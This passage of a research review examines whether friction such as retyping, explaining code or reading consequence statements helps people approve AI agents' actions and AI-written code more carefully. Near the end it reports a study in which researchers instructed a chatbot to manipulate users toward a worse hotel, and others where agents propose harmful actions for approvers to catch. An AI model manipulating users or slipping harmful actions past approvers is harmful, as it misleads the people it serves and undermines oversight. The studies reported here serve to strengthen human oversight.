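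A careless user can press "match" without looking at either screen. Requiring the user to type the code makes it hard to skip looking, because a made-up four-digit code has only a one in 10,000 chance of being right. Although "copy and enter" involves copying, it is closer to using the supplier's contract than to retyping the request, because the second device checks the typed code against its own.

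### What happened when people had to retype a name

Copying from the same screen can still help if it makes people notice something wrong. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues tested this in *Your Attention Please* (2013) with workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid tasks. The workers thought they were reviewing online games, but the researchers secretly ran the third game site. There, a box that looked like a Windows dialog offered to install Silverlight, a Microsoft browser plug-in.

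Some people saw "Microsoft Corporation" as the publisher, and others saw "Miicr0s0ft Corporation", with an extra i and zeros in place of the o's. In one version of the dialog, people had to retype the publisher's name before they could install the software. They couldn't paste it, but they could cancel at any time without typing anything.

In a second experiment, the game requested extra permissions. The harmless request was to store a website cookie, and the suspicious one was for access to every file and folder on the computer. The table shows how often people went ahead under four of the designs.

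| Design | Installed from false publisher | Installed from Microsoft | Granted access to all files | Granted a cookie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dialog | 60.9% (53 of 87) | 63.4% (64 of 101) | 50.6% (41 of 81) | 57.3% (47 of 82) |
| Key text in yellow on black | 39.4% (37 of 94) | 64.5% (71 of 110) | 37.8% (14 of 37) | 61.8% (21 of 34) |
| Moving highlight and five-second wait | 31.3% (30 of 96) | 59.6% (56 of 94) | 27.0% (10 of 37) | 36.1% (13 of 36) |
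| Retyping the key text | 32.3% (31 of 96) | 59.5% (50 of 84) | 7.1% (2 of 28) | 23.3% (7 of 30) |

With the ordinary dialog, people installed the software almost as often from the false publisher as from Microsoft. Retyping the publisher's name roughly halved the rate of unsafe approvals and hardly changed the rate of legitimate ones. This is good evidence that copying can make people notice a wrong name, even when they copy it from the request itself. They could recognise the error because they already knew how to spell Microsoft. An error in an unfamiliar account number would be much harder to recognise.

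People often noticed the odd spelling of the publisher's name but installed the software anyway. Of the 31 who had retyped the false name and installed the software, 23 later picked that name correctly from a list, so they had seen the spelling. In earlier trials, people who went ahead despite noticing it often said they felt safe because they had antivirus software. Copying the name couldn't correct their mistake about what the spelling meant for their safety.

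The other eight didn't identify the publisher, although they had just typed its name. With the ordinary dialog, 44 of the 53 who installed from the false publisher didn't identify it. Far fewer people therefore missed the name when they had to retype it, but retyping didn't guarantee that they took it in.

The researchers found that methods requiring less effort than retyping gave much of the same benefit. A moving highlight and a five-second wait reduced installations from the false publisher by as much as retyping did. Colouring the text also helped considerably. Retyping did reliably better than coloured text only when the researchers excluded people who had recognised the false publisher and installed the software anyway.

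In the permissions experiment, few people who had to retype a request granted it, whether it was for access to all their files (two of 28) or harmless (seven of 30). Some probably refused because they didn't think the game was worth the typing. The groups were small, and the advantage of retyping over the ordinary dialog was statistically reliable only after the researchers excluded people who knew what they were granting.

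A longer wait had a similar side effect. When the researchers extended the wait from five seconds to ten, the share of people granting access to all files fell from 27.0% to 18.9%, but the share granting a cookie also fell, from 36.1% to 23.5%. The extra delay seems to have put people off without helping them tell the two requests apart. Some people may have had their own reasons for refusing a harmless request, but the researchers assigned the designs at random, so those reasons shouldn't explain the differences between designs.

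Retyping was also the slowest design in both experiments. The researchers expected people to find it annoying and suggested using it only for decisions where a mistake would be especially serious.

### Does retyping keep working after many repetitions?

Each person in those two experiments saw one dialog, but an approver may see dozens of requests a day. People who see the same kind of message repeatedly tend to stop reading it, which psychologists call habituation. Habituation can spread to other messages. In one online experiment, people used to a frequent, ordinary notification paid less attention to a one-time security warning, especially if the two looked alike.

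In their third experiment, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues tried to produce this habit in a few minutes. They told workers to dismiss as many boxes as they could in five minutes by pressing "Yes". One line of text showed the number of boxes dismissed so far. After 150 seconds, it changed to an instruction to press "No" and finish the study early.

With the ordinary box, 14% of people pressed "No" the first time the instruction appeared. People using this box had dismissed many more boxes than those using the slower designs, so the researchers also tested it after only 22 repetitions, about as many as the slower groups saw, and 13% pressed "No". Among people who had to retype the line each time, about 73% did, the highest for any design. Yellow and black text, which had worked well on people seeing it for the first time, did little better than the ordinary box.

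The "Yes" button worked only after participants had retyped the line, so about a quarter of them must have typed an instruction to press "No" and then pressed "Yes". A few may have done this on purpose, since one participant reported carrying on because the task was fun. Others had probably copied the words without taking in their meaning.

The 73% could also be too high. People who found the typing tedious had more reason to try the "No" button as soon as it became available, whether or not they understood the instruction.

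This experiment tested people only after heavy repetition, so it couldn't show how much attention they had lost. In *Harder to Ignore?* (2014), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues added groups who saw the instruction after only a few boxes. With the ordinary box, repetition cut the proportion who responded to about a third. It caused no decline with the two designs that made people interact with the line of text, either by retyping it or by moving the mouse across it from left to right.

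With practice, the median time for swiping fell from 39 seconds for the first box to 3.9 seconds for the twentieth, while retyping stayed slow. The researchers therefore recommended swiping as more usable.

Busse, Fahl and colleagues (2019), in *Replication*, repeated the experiment with swiping and the ordinary box. They reprint the 2014 counts, so readers can compare the proportions of people who pressed "No" the first time they should have.

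| Boxes seen before the instruction | Ordinary, 2014 | Swiping, 2014 | Ordinary, 2019 | Swiping, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 58% | 28% | 55% |
| 3 | 40% | 58% | 22% | 44% |
| 20 | 21% | 55% | 15% | 37% |

Swiping did better than the ordinary box in both years. But in 2019 the proportion responding after a swipe fell from 55% to 37% as the repetitions increased, so swiping may not resist habituation as well as the earlier experiment suggested. Busse and colleagues did not retest retyping. Retyping may resist habituation better, because people have to look at the letters to type them but can swipe across a line without reading it. However, the evidence that retyping still helps after repetition comes from one research group and an artificial task that lasted a few minutes.

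The task also gave people little reason to care, since missing the instruction only meant spending longer on an easy job. In a further experiment, Busse and colleagues put money at stake. The 1,236 participants had to decide whether to open messages, and the researchers had told them to accept only those from the University of Bonn. Each box named the signer as either "University of Bonn" or "Unknown". Some participants earned a bonus of 2.5 or 10 cents for each correct acceptance, up to 50 cents, and lost the whole bonus if they accepted a message from "Unknown".

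The smaller bonus rate lowered the share of wrong choices by 12 percentage points, and the larger rate lowered it by 14. Swiping made no reliable difference for people who had started with one or three acceptable messages, but it roughly cancelled out the harm from repetition for those who had started with twenty. For people who hadn't formed a habit, having something to lose seems to have mattered more than having to swipe.

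Unlike an approver told only to "check the recipient", these participants also knew in advance which signer to accept, so they had something to compare the box with.

### Typing a name before deleting something

Some software makes people type the name of the thing they are about to delete. GitHub, a site where programmers store code, requires this before deleting a repository, which holds a project's files. According to its documentation, the purpose is to verify that this is the correct repository.

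How well typing a name to confirm a deletion works depends on where the user gets the name. Suppose a programmer wants to delete a repository called "billing-test" but has opened the page for "billing" by mistake. If she types the name she has in mind, it won't match and the deletion will stop. If she copies the name printed in the dialog, it will match and she will delete the wrong repository. A match therefore doesn't show whether the user supplied the name independently or just copied it.

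Some dialogs make the user type a fixed word such as "delete" instead. This may prevent an accidental deletion, but it can't reveal that the user has selected the wrong item, because the word is the same for every item. After enough deletions, typing it could become as automatic as pressing "OK".

The experiments with retyped publisher names are the closest evidence, but they may not apply well to deleting a repository. Their participants were responding to a request they hadn't expected. Someone deleting a repository has usually chosen to do it, so she may be less inclined to stop and look. But she also knows which repository she meant, so she has a better chance of noticing a wrong name if she reads it.

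The programmer in this example also has a name in mind already, an advantage that an approver often lacks. When an AI agent chooses the target, the approver may have to take the name from the request.

### Why French guarantors no longer copy a fixed statement

French law long used copying to protect people who guarantee someone else's debt. A parent might guarantee a child's business loan, for example, and have to repay the bank if the business fails. Under the old rule in the Consumer Code, an individual who signed a private guarantee in favour of a professional lender had to write out a prescribed statement by hand, and only that statement, or the guarantee was void.

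The statement guarantors wrote out named the debtor, the maximum sum and the duration. In it, they promised to repay the lender from their own income and property if the debtor didn't. Writing this out gave them a chance to notice how much they were promising and that their own savings were at risk.

But insisting on exact words caused disputes that had little to do with understanding. Guarantors who wanted to escape their debts went to court over small departures from the prescribed text, and judges had to decide which departures mattered. Guarantors could benefit from a copying mistake even if they had understood everything, but not from a failure to understand text they had copied perfectly.

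In September 2021, the government issued an ordinance replacing the rule for guarantees signed from January 2022. Parliament had authorised the reform in a 2019 law, whose stated aims were to make the rules on guarantees clearer and more effective while still protecting individual guarantors.

Under the new Article 2297 of the Civil Code, guarantors must still add a statement themselves, but the law now prescribes its content instead of its exact wording. They must state that they will pay the creditor what the debtor owes if the debtor defaults, up to a maximum amount. The guarantee is still void without this statement.

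The law still requires guarantors to give the maximum amount in both words and figures, and if the two differ, the amount in words applies. Writing the sum twice can expose a slip, such as a missing zero, but not a wrong amount that the guarantor copied from the bank's draft in both forms.

Guarantors can also give up the right to make the creditor pursue the debtor first, but only if their statement acknowledges that they can't insist on this. The requirement draws attention to a consequence that people could easily miss when they agree to "guarantee" a loan.

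Guarantors can choose their own words, but the statement still isn't teach-back. A bank can supply a model text for the guarantor to copy, and the law doesn't require anyone to ask what the guarantor thinks it means.

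## Does having to explain AI-written code make people understand it?

Novice programmers who had to explain AI-written code before they could use it were later much better at repairing it than novices who could accept it with one click. This evidence comes from a single experiment, reported in *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (Sankaranarayanan, 2026). The experiment can't show how much of the difference came from the explaining itself. Unlike a French guarantor's statement, each explanation had a reader, a language model that marked it and made the programmer try again if it was poor.

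### How the Explanation Gate worked

Sankaranarayanan recruited 78 people in the United States, 53 undergraduates and 25 recent coding bootcamp graduates. They knew basic JavaScript, a programming language for websites, but had no professional experience with React, a JavaScript toolkit for building apps. They had 90 minutes to build a React app in which students log in, choose courses and get a warning when two courses clash.

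There were three groups of 26 programmers. The first wrote the app by hand. The second could ask Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an AI model made by Anthropic, for code and add it to the app by pressing "Apply". The third had the same model, but a plugin blocked any sizeable piece of AI-written code until the programmer had passed the "Explanation Gate".

At the gate, the programmer had to explain the code's causal logic in a box and answer the question "How does it handle state updates?" An app's state is the information it currently holds, such as the list of chosen courses. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored the answer from 1 to 5, with 3 as the pass mark. The table gives the scoring rubric with shortened versions of the paper's sample answers.

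| Score | What the explanation does | Sample answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Restates the code, or is circular or irrelevant | Clicking the button adds the course to the list |
| 2 | Identifies one relevant feature but doesn't connect ideas | A function sends the course's ID to the database, then changes the screen |
| 3 | Explains cause and effect between the parts | The app waits for the database to confirm before it updates the list, so the two can't disagree |
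| 4 | Begins to cover unusual cases or limitations | The code copes with a failed request, but the student isn't sure about a timeout |
| 5 | Covers unusual cases and the wider design, and can apply the idea elsewhere | The app updates the list first and undoes the change if the request fails |

The answer that scores 2 reasonably paraphrases what the code does, but it fails. To pass, the programmer had to explain why the code works, which most teach-back does not require.

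After a failed explanation, GPT-4o asked two or three guiding questions meant to point towards the missing idea without giving it away. Programmers could try again as often as necessary, but the code stayed blocked until an explanation passed. They needed 2.4 attempts per gate on average. Of the rejected explanations, 62% only repeated the prompt or the names of variables.

### What happened when the code broke

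After the building phase, Sankaranarayanan took AI access away from everyone and put a fault into the part of each app that enrols a student on a course. The code no longer waited for the database to confirm an enrolment before showing it, and it couldn't undo the change if the request failed, so a course could appear on screen and then vanish when the user refreshed the page. Participants had 30 minutes to find the cause and fix it by hand.

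| Group | Average score on 12 automated tests of the app | Average building time | Repaired the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote by hand | 65.2% | 88.4 minutes | 69.2% (18 of 26) |
| AI without the gate | 92.4% | 48.2 minutes | 23.1% (6 of 26) |
| AI with the gate | 89.1% | 64.6 minutes | 61.5% (16 of 26) |

The two AI groups built apps of similar quality. The gap of 3.3 percentage points was less than half of one test out of twelve and wasn't statistically reliable. The finished apps didn't show how few participants in the group without the gate could repair their own.

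The 38-percentage-point difference in repairs is large, but the estimate is imprecise because the groups were small. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from 14 to 63 points.

People who faced the gate took about 16 minutes longer to build the app, an increase of a third. They typically spent 14.2 minutes at the gate in total and encountered it 6.6 times on average, or roughly two minutes each time. That is a small delay for someone building an app in an afternoon, but an approver who handled 30 requests a day at this rate would spend an hour a day explaining them.

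At first, 72% of participants called the gate annoying or an obstacle. But 64% of those who later repaired the fault, or about ten people, said they had known where to look only because of the gate.

### Was it the explaining that helped?

The gate may have directed participants too closely to the later fault. They had to explain how the code handled state updates, and the fault was in a state update. The sample answer that scored 3 even describes waiting for the database to confirm, the step that Sankaranarayanan later removed. Participants may therefore have learned mainly about the one part of the app that the repair task tested. A fault in the code that detects clashing courses would have better tested whether they understood the app as a whole.

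The gate also combined several checks. "How does it handle state updates?" is a comprehension question, though the programmer answered it in their own words. The guiding questions after a failure also made the gate similar to a test with feedback. The clinical trials of teach-back have the same problem.

No group in the experiment spent the extra time that the gate took copying the code or just waiting, so the results don't separate the effect of explaining from the effect of delay. Delay could well matter, since a moving highlight and a five-second wait protected people from the false software publisher as well as retyping did. Sankaranarayanan argues that the gate must have caused the difference in repairs, because the two AI groups otherwise had the same model and task. That is reasonable for the gate as a whole, but Sankaranarayanan also concedes that the friction itself, apart from the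 explaining, may have contributed.

It is also unclear how well GPT-4o marked the explanations. An expert in learning design helped calibrate the rubric, but the paper doesn't report how often the model's scores agreed with a person's. Nobody can check this afterwards, because the plugin recorded only the length and score of each explanation. Without the text, it's also hard to know how Sankaranarayanan worked out that 62% of the rejected explanations were repetition.

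Some weak explanations probably got through. One participant in the gate group gave explanations that the paper describes as circular. This person's app still scored 82%, but they couldn't repair the fault. The paper doesn't mention any safeguard against pasting in an explanation from Claude, although the number of rejections suggests that most people wrote their own.

For someone approving an agent's actions, the experiment's biggest limitation is that it measured how well participants repaired code later, not what they decided at the gate. A programmer can correctly explain how a harmful piece of code works and still add it to the app. Sankaranarayanan didn't plant bad code for participants to refuse, so the experiment didn't measure the unsafe approval rate. The participants were also novices, who had a lot to learn from each explanation. Sankaranarayanan acknowledges that experienced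 programmers might find the gate burdensome and get no benefit from it.

### Explaining code compared with typing it out

An earlier pair of experiments comes closer to comparing explanation with copying, and its results are less encouraging. In *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code*, Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues (2024) divided 82 students on a university programming course into eight groups of 10 or 11. One group received AI-written code with an explanation. Another had to type over every line of the code while on-screen notes explained each expression. A third had to answer three to five questions about parts of the code in their own words, and a language model scored the answers and gave feedback. The other groups did exercises such as putting scrambled lines in order.

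The students then solved similar problems without AI. None of the seven techniques did reliably better than just receiving the code. Students who chose the next step from a list of options before each line appeared did best, averaging 58.3 on the later problems, compared with 31.5 for those who just received the code. Even this gap could have been due to chance, because the groups were so small. Kazemitabaar and colleagues calculated that they would have needed 153 participants to be likely to detect differences of the size they saw.

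Retyping the code took about 17 minutes on average, compared with 10 minutes for just receiving it. One student said retyping encouraged attention to "small details" but also found it "extremely annoying", and another called it tedious. Some students who explained parts of the code felt they had understood "little bits of it" and not the whole. Approvers who explained a long request one piece at a time might have the same trouble.

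In the second experiment, 42 students each tried three designs. In one, they had to describe in their own words what the next line should do before they could see it, and a language model checked their descriptions and gave hints. In another, they predicted the values the program would calculate, then explained the purpose of that part of the code. In the third, they just received the code. On later tasks without AI, students averaged 55.0 after describing each step, 64.3 after predicting and explaining, and 57.6 after receiving the code. These differences were not statistically reliable either, even though predicting and explaining took nearly three times as long as receiving the code.

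Describing each step did make students' confidence match their ability better than the other designs did. This matters because people who wrongly believe they understand have no reason to ask for help.

These results don't contradict the Explanation Gate experiment, because the students had to write new code or fill in missing lines, while participants in that experiment had to repair an app they had just built. But the results make it harder to assume that explaining code with feedback will generally improve understanding. They also don't settle how explaining compares with copying, because the students who typed over the code saw explanations as they typed.

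### What people do when nobody makes them explain

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) studied how well people understand code when an AI agent writes it and they are free to review it as they like. They had 54 computer science students build a web version of noughts and crosses in which each player makes two moves per turn. Half used an agent that edited their files directly. The others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write most of the code themselves.

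The agent users built better games in less time but did much worse on a quiz about their own code. The researchers assigned the tools at random, so this is good evidence that using the agent reduced understanding. The agent users did worse on three of the four kinds of question. The exception was questions about how the website would change if a piece of its code changed, which are the closest of the four to consequence questions.

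Balepur and colleagues then looked at how the 27 agent users had worked. The table shows the average quiz score of the students who did each thing at least once, so most students appear in several rows. The last column gives the same students' average score on an earlier quiz about general web programming.

| What the student did | Students | Quiz on own code | Earlier quiz |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Writing prompts** | | | |
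| Put the task into programming terms | 9 | 74.3% | 68.4% |
| Asked the agent to fix a problem | 5 | 69.2% | 66.2% |
| Copied the task's criteria | 25 | 65.4% | 66.8% |
| Asked the agent to explain the code | 6 | 63.5% | 69.2% |
| **Reviewing changes** | | | |
| Accepted each file's changes separately | 7 | 77.7% | 71.4% |
| Accepted all the changes at once | 20 | 66.4% | 66.9% |
| Edited or rejected changes | 15 | 66.1% | 68.2% |
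| Sent another prompt, which accepted the changes automatically | 6 | 61.5% | 60.3% |

The paper reports that students who copied the task's criteria into their prompts understood their code least, though in its own figures, those who asked for explanations scored slightly lower. Students who automatically accepted changes understood less than those who reviewed each file.

The students chose how to work, so copying or automatic acceptance may not have caused the poor understanding. Those who already understood the code could more easily name its parts in a prompt or judge each file. Students who reviewed each file had also done better on the earlier quiz. The researchers adjusted for those scores and found similar patterns, but a short quiz can't measure everything that makes one student more careful or interested than another. They describe this part of their analysis as exploratory.

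The students who asked for explanations were probably already confused, since an explanation seems unlikely to make code harder to understand. The Explanation Gate experiment found the opposite pattern. Among people who used AI without the gate, the six who repaired the fault had asked an average of 4.2 explanatory questions, compared with 0.4 for those who failed. With only six people in each case, either pattern could easily be misleading.

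Careful people may also invent their own checks. Ahmad (2026), in *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects*, quotes a student who rewrote AI-written code and made sure they understood it before using it. A student this careful would probably do well on a comprehension quiz even if the rewriting achieved nothing. Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) gave 15 graduate students tasks in an unfamiliar program, with and without the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. The students completed the tasks better with Copilot but understood the program no better. Those with higher comprehension went back from writing code to reading it 4.7 times as often as the others, but this could be a result of their understanding rather than a cause.

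These students were also copying the task's criteria into the prompt as the quickest way to instruct the agent, not to confirm what it proposed to do. Their results therefore provide very little evidence about whether an approver should retype a request.

### Finding faults in code someone else wrote

Finding a fault in code is closer to an approver's job than answering a quiz about it. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) had 35 students, academics and professional developers write one short program by hand and another with an AI chatbot. For a third task, participants only read the description. The researchers then planted faults in each participant's two programs and in a ready-made solution to the third task, and asked the participants to find them.

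Participants found 88.5% of the faults in code they had written themselves, 80.0% in code they had produced with the chatbot and 66.9% in code they had never seen. In the unseen code, 12.7% of the places they marked as faulty were correct, compared with about 3% in the other two. Participants who had copied more of the task description into their prompts took longer to find faults in the resulting code, but this is also only a correlation.

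People had some idea of how well they understood. Participants who rated their understanding of a program higher on a five-point scale tended to find its faults faster, and Balepur and colleagues likewise found that students' ratings correlated with their quiz scores. A graded rating may therefore be more informative than a yes or no to "Do you understand?", at least from programmers who have just worked on the code.

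In Oertel and colleagues' experiment, people reading code they hadn't seen before missed a third of the faults, even though they knew there were some to find. Someone approving code is often in the same position. Nobody in the experiment was asked to explain the code before searching it, so it can't show whether explaining the code would have helped them find more faults.

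## Do questions about consequences lead to better approvals of AI actions?

Telling approvers what an action will lead to probably makes them approve fewer unsafe requests. It is much less clear whether asking them to work out the consequences themselves has the same effect. Two experiments from 2026 come closest to testing this. In one, people answered questions about an AI's plan before giving their final judgment of it. In the other, some approvers saw a statement of what the action would do. Neither experiment had approvers predict the result of a proposed action and then counted the unsafe actions they approved.

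A question that someone has to answer before going ahead is a cognitive forcing function, a step in an interface that makes a person think about a machine's output before accepting it. The Explanation Gate is another example. Designers hope such steps will reduce overreliance, or accepting an AI's output when it is wrong.

### Questions about an AI's plan

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of question on 214 people, most of them in the UK. Each person reviewed an AI's work on five writing tasks, seeing a plan of the steps the AI would take and a draft based on that plan for each task. The researchers had prepared both in advance with GPT-4o, so everyone saw the same plans and drafts. Three of the five plans contained a deliberate error, which carried over into the draft.

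One task was to report on user reviews of a note-taking app. Many reviewers complained that the app lost their reminders or failed to sync. The faulty step in the plan was to emphasise the positive comments, so the draft described the users as largely happy.

Participants rated how ready the plan and draft were to use. They then completed their group's task, rated the work again and wrote feedback on it.

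| Group | People | What they did between the two ratings |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 60 | Pressed "Proceed" |
| Assumption questions | 45 | Chose at least one step of the plan and picked the assumptions behind it from a list |
| What-if questions | 50 | Chose the most critical step and wrote what would happen if it failed or changed |
| Both | 59 | Answered the assumption questions, then the what-if questions |

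GPT-4o wrote a list of assumptions for each step. For example, one plan for a library notice began with writing an engaging first sentence. The options were that people are more likely to read a notice with a clear, appealing opening, and that dramatic, promotional language is more engaging. The researchers didn't treat either kind of question as having right answers, so the questions were not a test with feedback.

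The researchers counted participants as overreliant when their feedback accepted a faulty plan or draft. Overreliance was lowest after assumption questions and highest after what-if questions, and only these two groups differed reliably. The effect was small, with a Cramér's V of 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. For two groups of these sizes, that corresponds to a gap of at most about 20 percentage points. The reported figures also imply that the researchers treated all 285 responses as independent, although each of the 95 participants gave three, and this makes the result look more certain than it is.

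Neither kind of question made a reliable difference compared with no questions. The assumption questions may have helped, the what-if questions may have done harm, or both may be true. Answering both kinds of question didn't reliably reduce overreliance either.

Another analysis in the paper adjusts for differences between people and tasks, and seems to give the opposite result. It estimates accuracy at 33% after assumption questions, 52% after no questions and 58% after what-if questions. The researchers probably coded mistakes as correct answers by accident, because the same analysis shows people doing better on the faulty plans, whereas the raw results show them doing worse. Until someone clears this up, the adjusted figures can't be used to support either kind of question.

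According to the paper's abstract, participants found the what-if questions more helpful, but their ratings of the two kinds did not differ reliably. People who answered both kinds gave the highest ratings for helpfulness. In separate interviews with 12 people who tried both, six preferred the assumption questions and four the what-if questions. One interviewee had skimmed the draft about the app and didn't know how to start checking it. The assumption question led them back to a step that seemed to rely on information the AI didn't have.

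The two kinds of question also differed in format. The assumption questions came with options written for each step, whereas the what-if questions were the same for every task and needed a typed answer. The advantage of the assumption questions may therefore have come from their tailored options, which give the reader ideas about what might be wrong with a plan.

### Why a what-if question is not a consequence question

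The what-if questions were about what would happen if the plan were different, but an approver has to decide whether the plan should go ahead as written. A consequence question is about what will happen if it does.

In the app task, a participant might have chosen "read and categorize user reviews" as the most critical step and written that the report would be worthless without it. That answer is true but unrelated to the faulty step. A consequence question might have been "Will the product team learn from this report that reminders are disappearing on Android phones?" Anyone who checked the draft would have found only praise for the reminders.

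The same thing could happen with the request to delete old database snapshots. If the approver were asked what would happen with a cut-off of 60 days instead of 90, she could correctly say that the agent would delete more snapshots, but she would still know nothing about the customer's January records.

A what-if question can expose an error if the person happens to pick the faulty step. Someone who imagined the app report without its emphasis on positive comments might have realised that it would be less cheerful and more accurate. But people choose the step that seems most important, and the faulty one may look minor.

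Assumption questions are closer to what an approver needs. If she had to say what the storage request assumes, she might answer that nobody needs snapshots older than 90 days, and then check whether that was true. This could be one reason the assumption questions did better, though Ghosh and colleagues didn't test it. The poor results of their what-if questions are therefore weak evidence against asking what a proposed action will do.

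### Showing approvers the consequence

Hossain and colleagues told approvers the consequence of an action instead of asking them for it. Their experiment had 80 volunteers in four groups. One group of 20 saw conventional requests, including the one to send a file built from raw invoices. Each volunteer decided on 12 requests, half of them harmful, for a total of 960 decisions.

A second group also saw the exact details of the action, such as the file and the recipient. A third saw those details, the user's original instructions and a chronological log of everything the agent had done.

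The fourth group saw the same facts as the third, but a statement just above the buttons described the combined effect of the earlier steps and the proposed one. In the invoice scenario, approvers read that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that approving the request would send it to the auditor. To recognize that this broke the user's rule, they had to compare the statement with the instruction to send only summary totals, which appeared at the top of the screen.

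| What approvers saw | Unsafe approval rate | Legitimate approval rate | Comprehension questions correct | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional request | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| Instructions and full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts with a consequence statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

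Most of the improvement came from giving approvers more information. The log lowered the unsafe approval rate by 22.5 percentage points, and the consequence statement lowered it by another 8.3. After adjusting for task type, task length and request order, the estimated reduction from the statement was 7.9 points. The 95% credible interval, the range with a 95% chance of containing the true effect under the model, ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the statement may not have reduced unsafe approvals any further than the log alone.

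The improvement in comprehension from the log to the statement was just as uncertain. The statement saved about five seconds per decision compared with the log, but the lower end of the interval for that saving was only a tenth of a second. Approvers took twice as long with the statement as with a conventional request, and found the work considerably more demanding.

The statement seemed useful in long tasks. When the agent had taken 12 steps, approvers who saw the statement let through 13 of 60 harmful requests, compared with 20 of 60 for those who saw the log. But when the harm depended on how several steps were connected, both groups let through 7 of 30. A sentence or two may be too short to explain that a file came from a second file, which came from a third that the user had said to keep private. These numbers are too small to show for certain where the statement helps.

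The experiment has other weaknesses. The volunteers were unpaid, and Hossain and colleagues don't report assigning them to groups at random, so the groups may have differed from the start. Every statement the volunteers saw was correct.

In real use, a program has to work out the consequence, and it can get it wrong. The researchers tested such a program separately on scripted cases. It flagged 107 of 120 harmful cases and five of 120 harmless ones. In 80 of the harmful cases, the program had to consider the agent's earlier steps. It caught 69 of these with a complete record of the agent's actions, but only 51 when parts of the record were missing. An approver who relied on the program's statements would have had little warning of the cases it missed.

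### The cost when unsafe requests are rare

Suppose only 10 of 1,000 requests are unsafe, instead of half, and approvers behave as they did in the experiment. With conventional requests, they would approve 5.5 of the 10 unsafe requests and refuse 82.5 of the 990 legitimate ones. With the consequence statement, they would approve 2.4 unsafe requests and refuse about 140 legitimate ones.

The statement would therefore prevent about three unsafe approvals and cause about 58 more mistaken refusals, or 19 for each unsafe approval prevented. At 17 extra seconds per request, it would also add almost five hours of approvers' time, if the median times are close to the averages.

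The balance depends heavily on how common unsafe requests are.

| Unsafe requests per 1,000 | Unsafe approvals prevented | Extra legitimate requests refused | Extra refusals per unsafe approval prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500, as in the experiment | 154 | 29 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 31 | 53 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 58 | 19 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 58 | 189 |

It may be reasonable to accept nineteen mistaken refusals to prevent one disaster. If an approver wrongly stops an agent from deleting old snapshots, someone can look into it and approve the deletion the next day. If she wrongly allows it, a customer's records may be gone for good. For requests to read a harmless file, nineteen mistaken refusals would be too many, because a mistaken approval would do little damage and the refusals would keep interrupting useful work.

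These figures are rough. Approvers allowed 110 of 120 legitimate requests with the conventional interface and 103 with the statement, so the estimate of extra refusals is based on a difference of only seven decisions. Even if every decision is treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the change in the refusal rate runs from a fall of 2 percentage points to a rise of 14. The number of extra refusals per 1,000 requests could therefore be zero or more than 130. The reduction in unsafe approvals is more certain, at roughly two to four of the 10.

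Approvers would probably behave differently if unsafe requests were rare. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main danger then. Approvers who had stopped reading carefully would refuse fewer legitimate requests than the table shows, but might also approve more unsafe ones.

### The mixed record of cognitive forcing

Making people think before they accept an AI's advice has worked in some experiments and not in others. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) describe a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues as an early success. Forcing functions, such as making people commit to their own judgment before seeing the AI's recommendation, reduced overreliance more reliably than explanations did. But Ghosh and colleagues note that people often found the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome.

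The benefits may also go mainly to people who already like to think hard. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* cites evidence that cognitive forcing helps people more if they have a high "need for cognition", meaning they tend to take on mental effort that isn't required. If so, a forcing function does least for approvers who are most likely to click without thinking. *Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles people give to language models, cites work in which forcing functions may even have made people defer more to the machine.

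Cognitive forcing also failed in a psychiatric experiment by Vejandla and colleagues with 373 participants. According to a summary by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, three forcing techniques did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on decisions about the risk of violence. The failure was clearest among people with a low need for cognition.

Bias may be an especially hard problem for this method. An AI that overestimates the danger posed by one group of patients can give a plausible recommendation in every case. The pattern only appears when someone compares many cases, so thinking harder about one patient doesn't reveal it. Similarly, thinking harder about a request doesn't give an approver a crucial fact that the request leaves out.

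Changing the form of the AI's advice worked better in a related experiment. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* reports on 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts who decided whether to call for medical help or the police in mental health emergencies. When a biased system recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the system flagged a description without recommending anything, their decisions stayed as unbiased as they were without advice. This somewhat supports stating an action's consequence and leaving the decision to the approver, as Hossain and colleagues did.

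Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested whether a warning works better when people have to reply to it. They had 150 people in the US plan a trip and research a presentation with a chatbot, which the researchers had instructed to manipulate them at certain points. For example, it praised a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than another nearby. For some participants, a cartoon dog on the screen barked whenever a separate program detected manipulation, and a message encouraged them to think about it. One group could dismiss the message, while another had to type a reply before continuing.

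Without any intervention, people went along with 71.7% of the manipulative suggestions. The dismissible warning lowered this to 53.7%. With the compulsory reply the figure was 63.0%, which was not reliably different from either of the other rates. Each group had only 30 people, so the experiment doesn't show that typing a reply weakened the warning, but it gives designers little reason to expect a compulsory reply to make a warning work better.

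The dismissible warning worked even though participants rarely used a button for reporting manipulative messages. Four in five participants across the whole experiment never used it. People can evidently act more safely even when they can't identify what is wrong or don't bother to.

Following a chatbot's suggestion about an imaginary holiday is also much less serious than approving a payment or a deletion. The compulsory reply might have helped more if participants had stood to lose something. In that reply, participants reflected on how the chatbot was treating them rather than answering a question about consequences.

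### Clearer displays and false confidence

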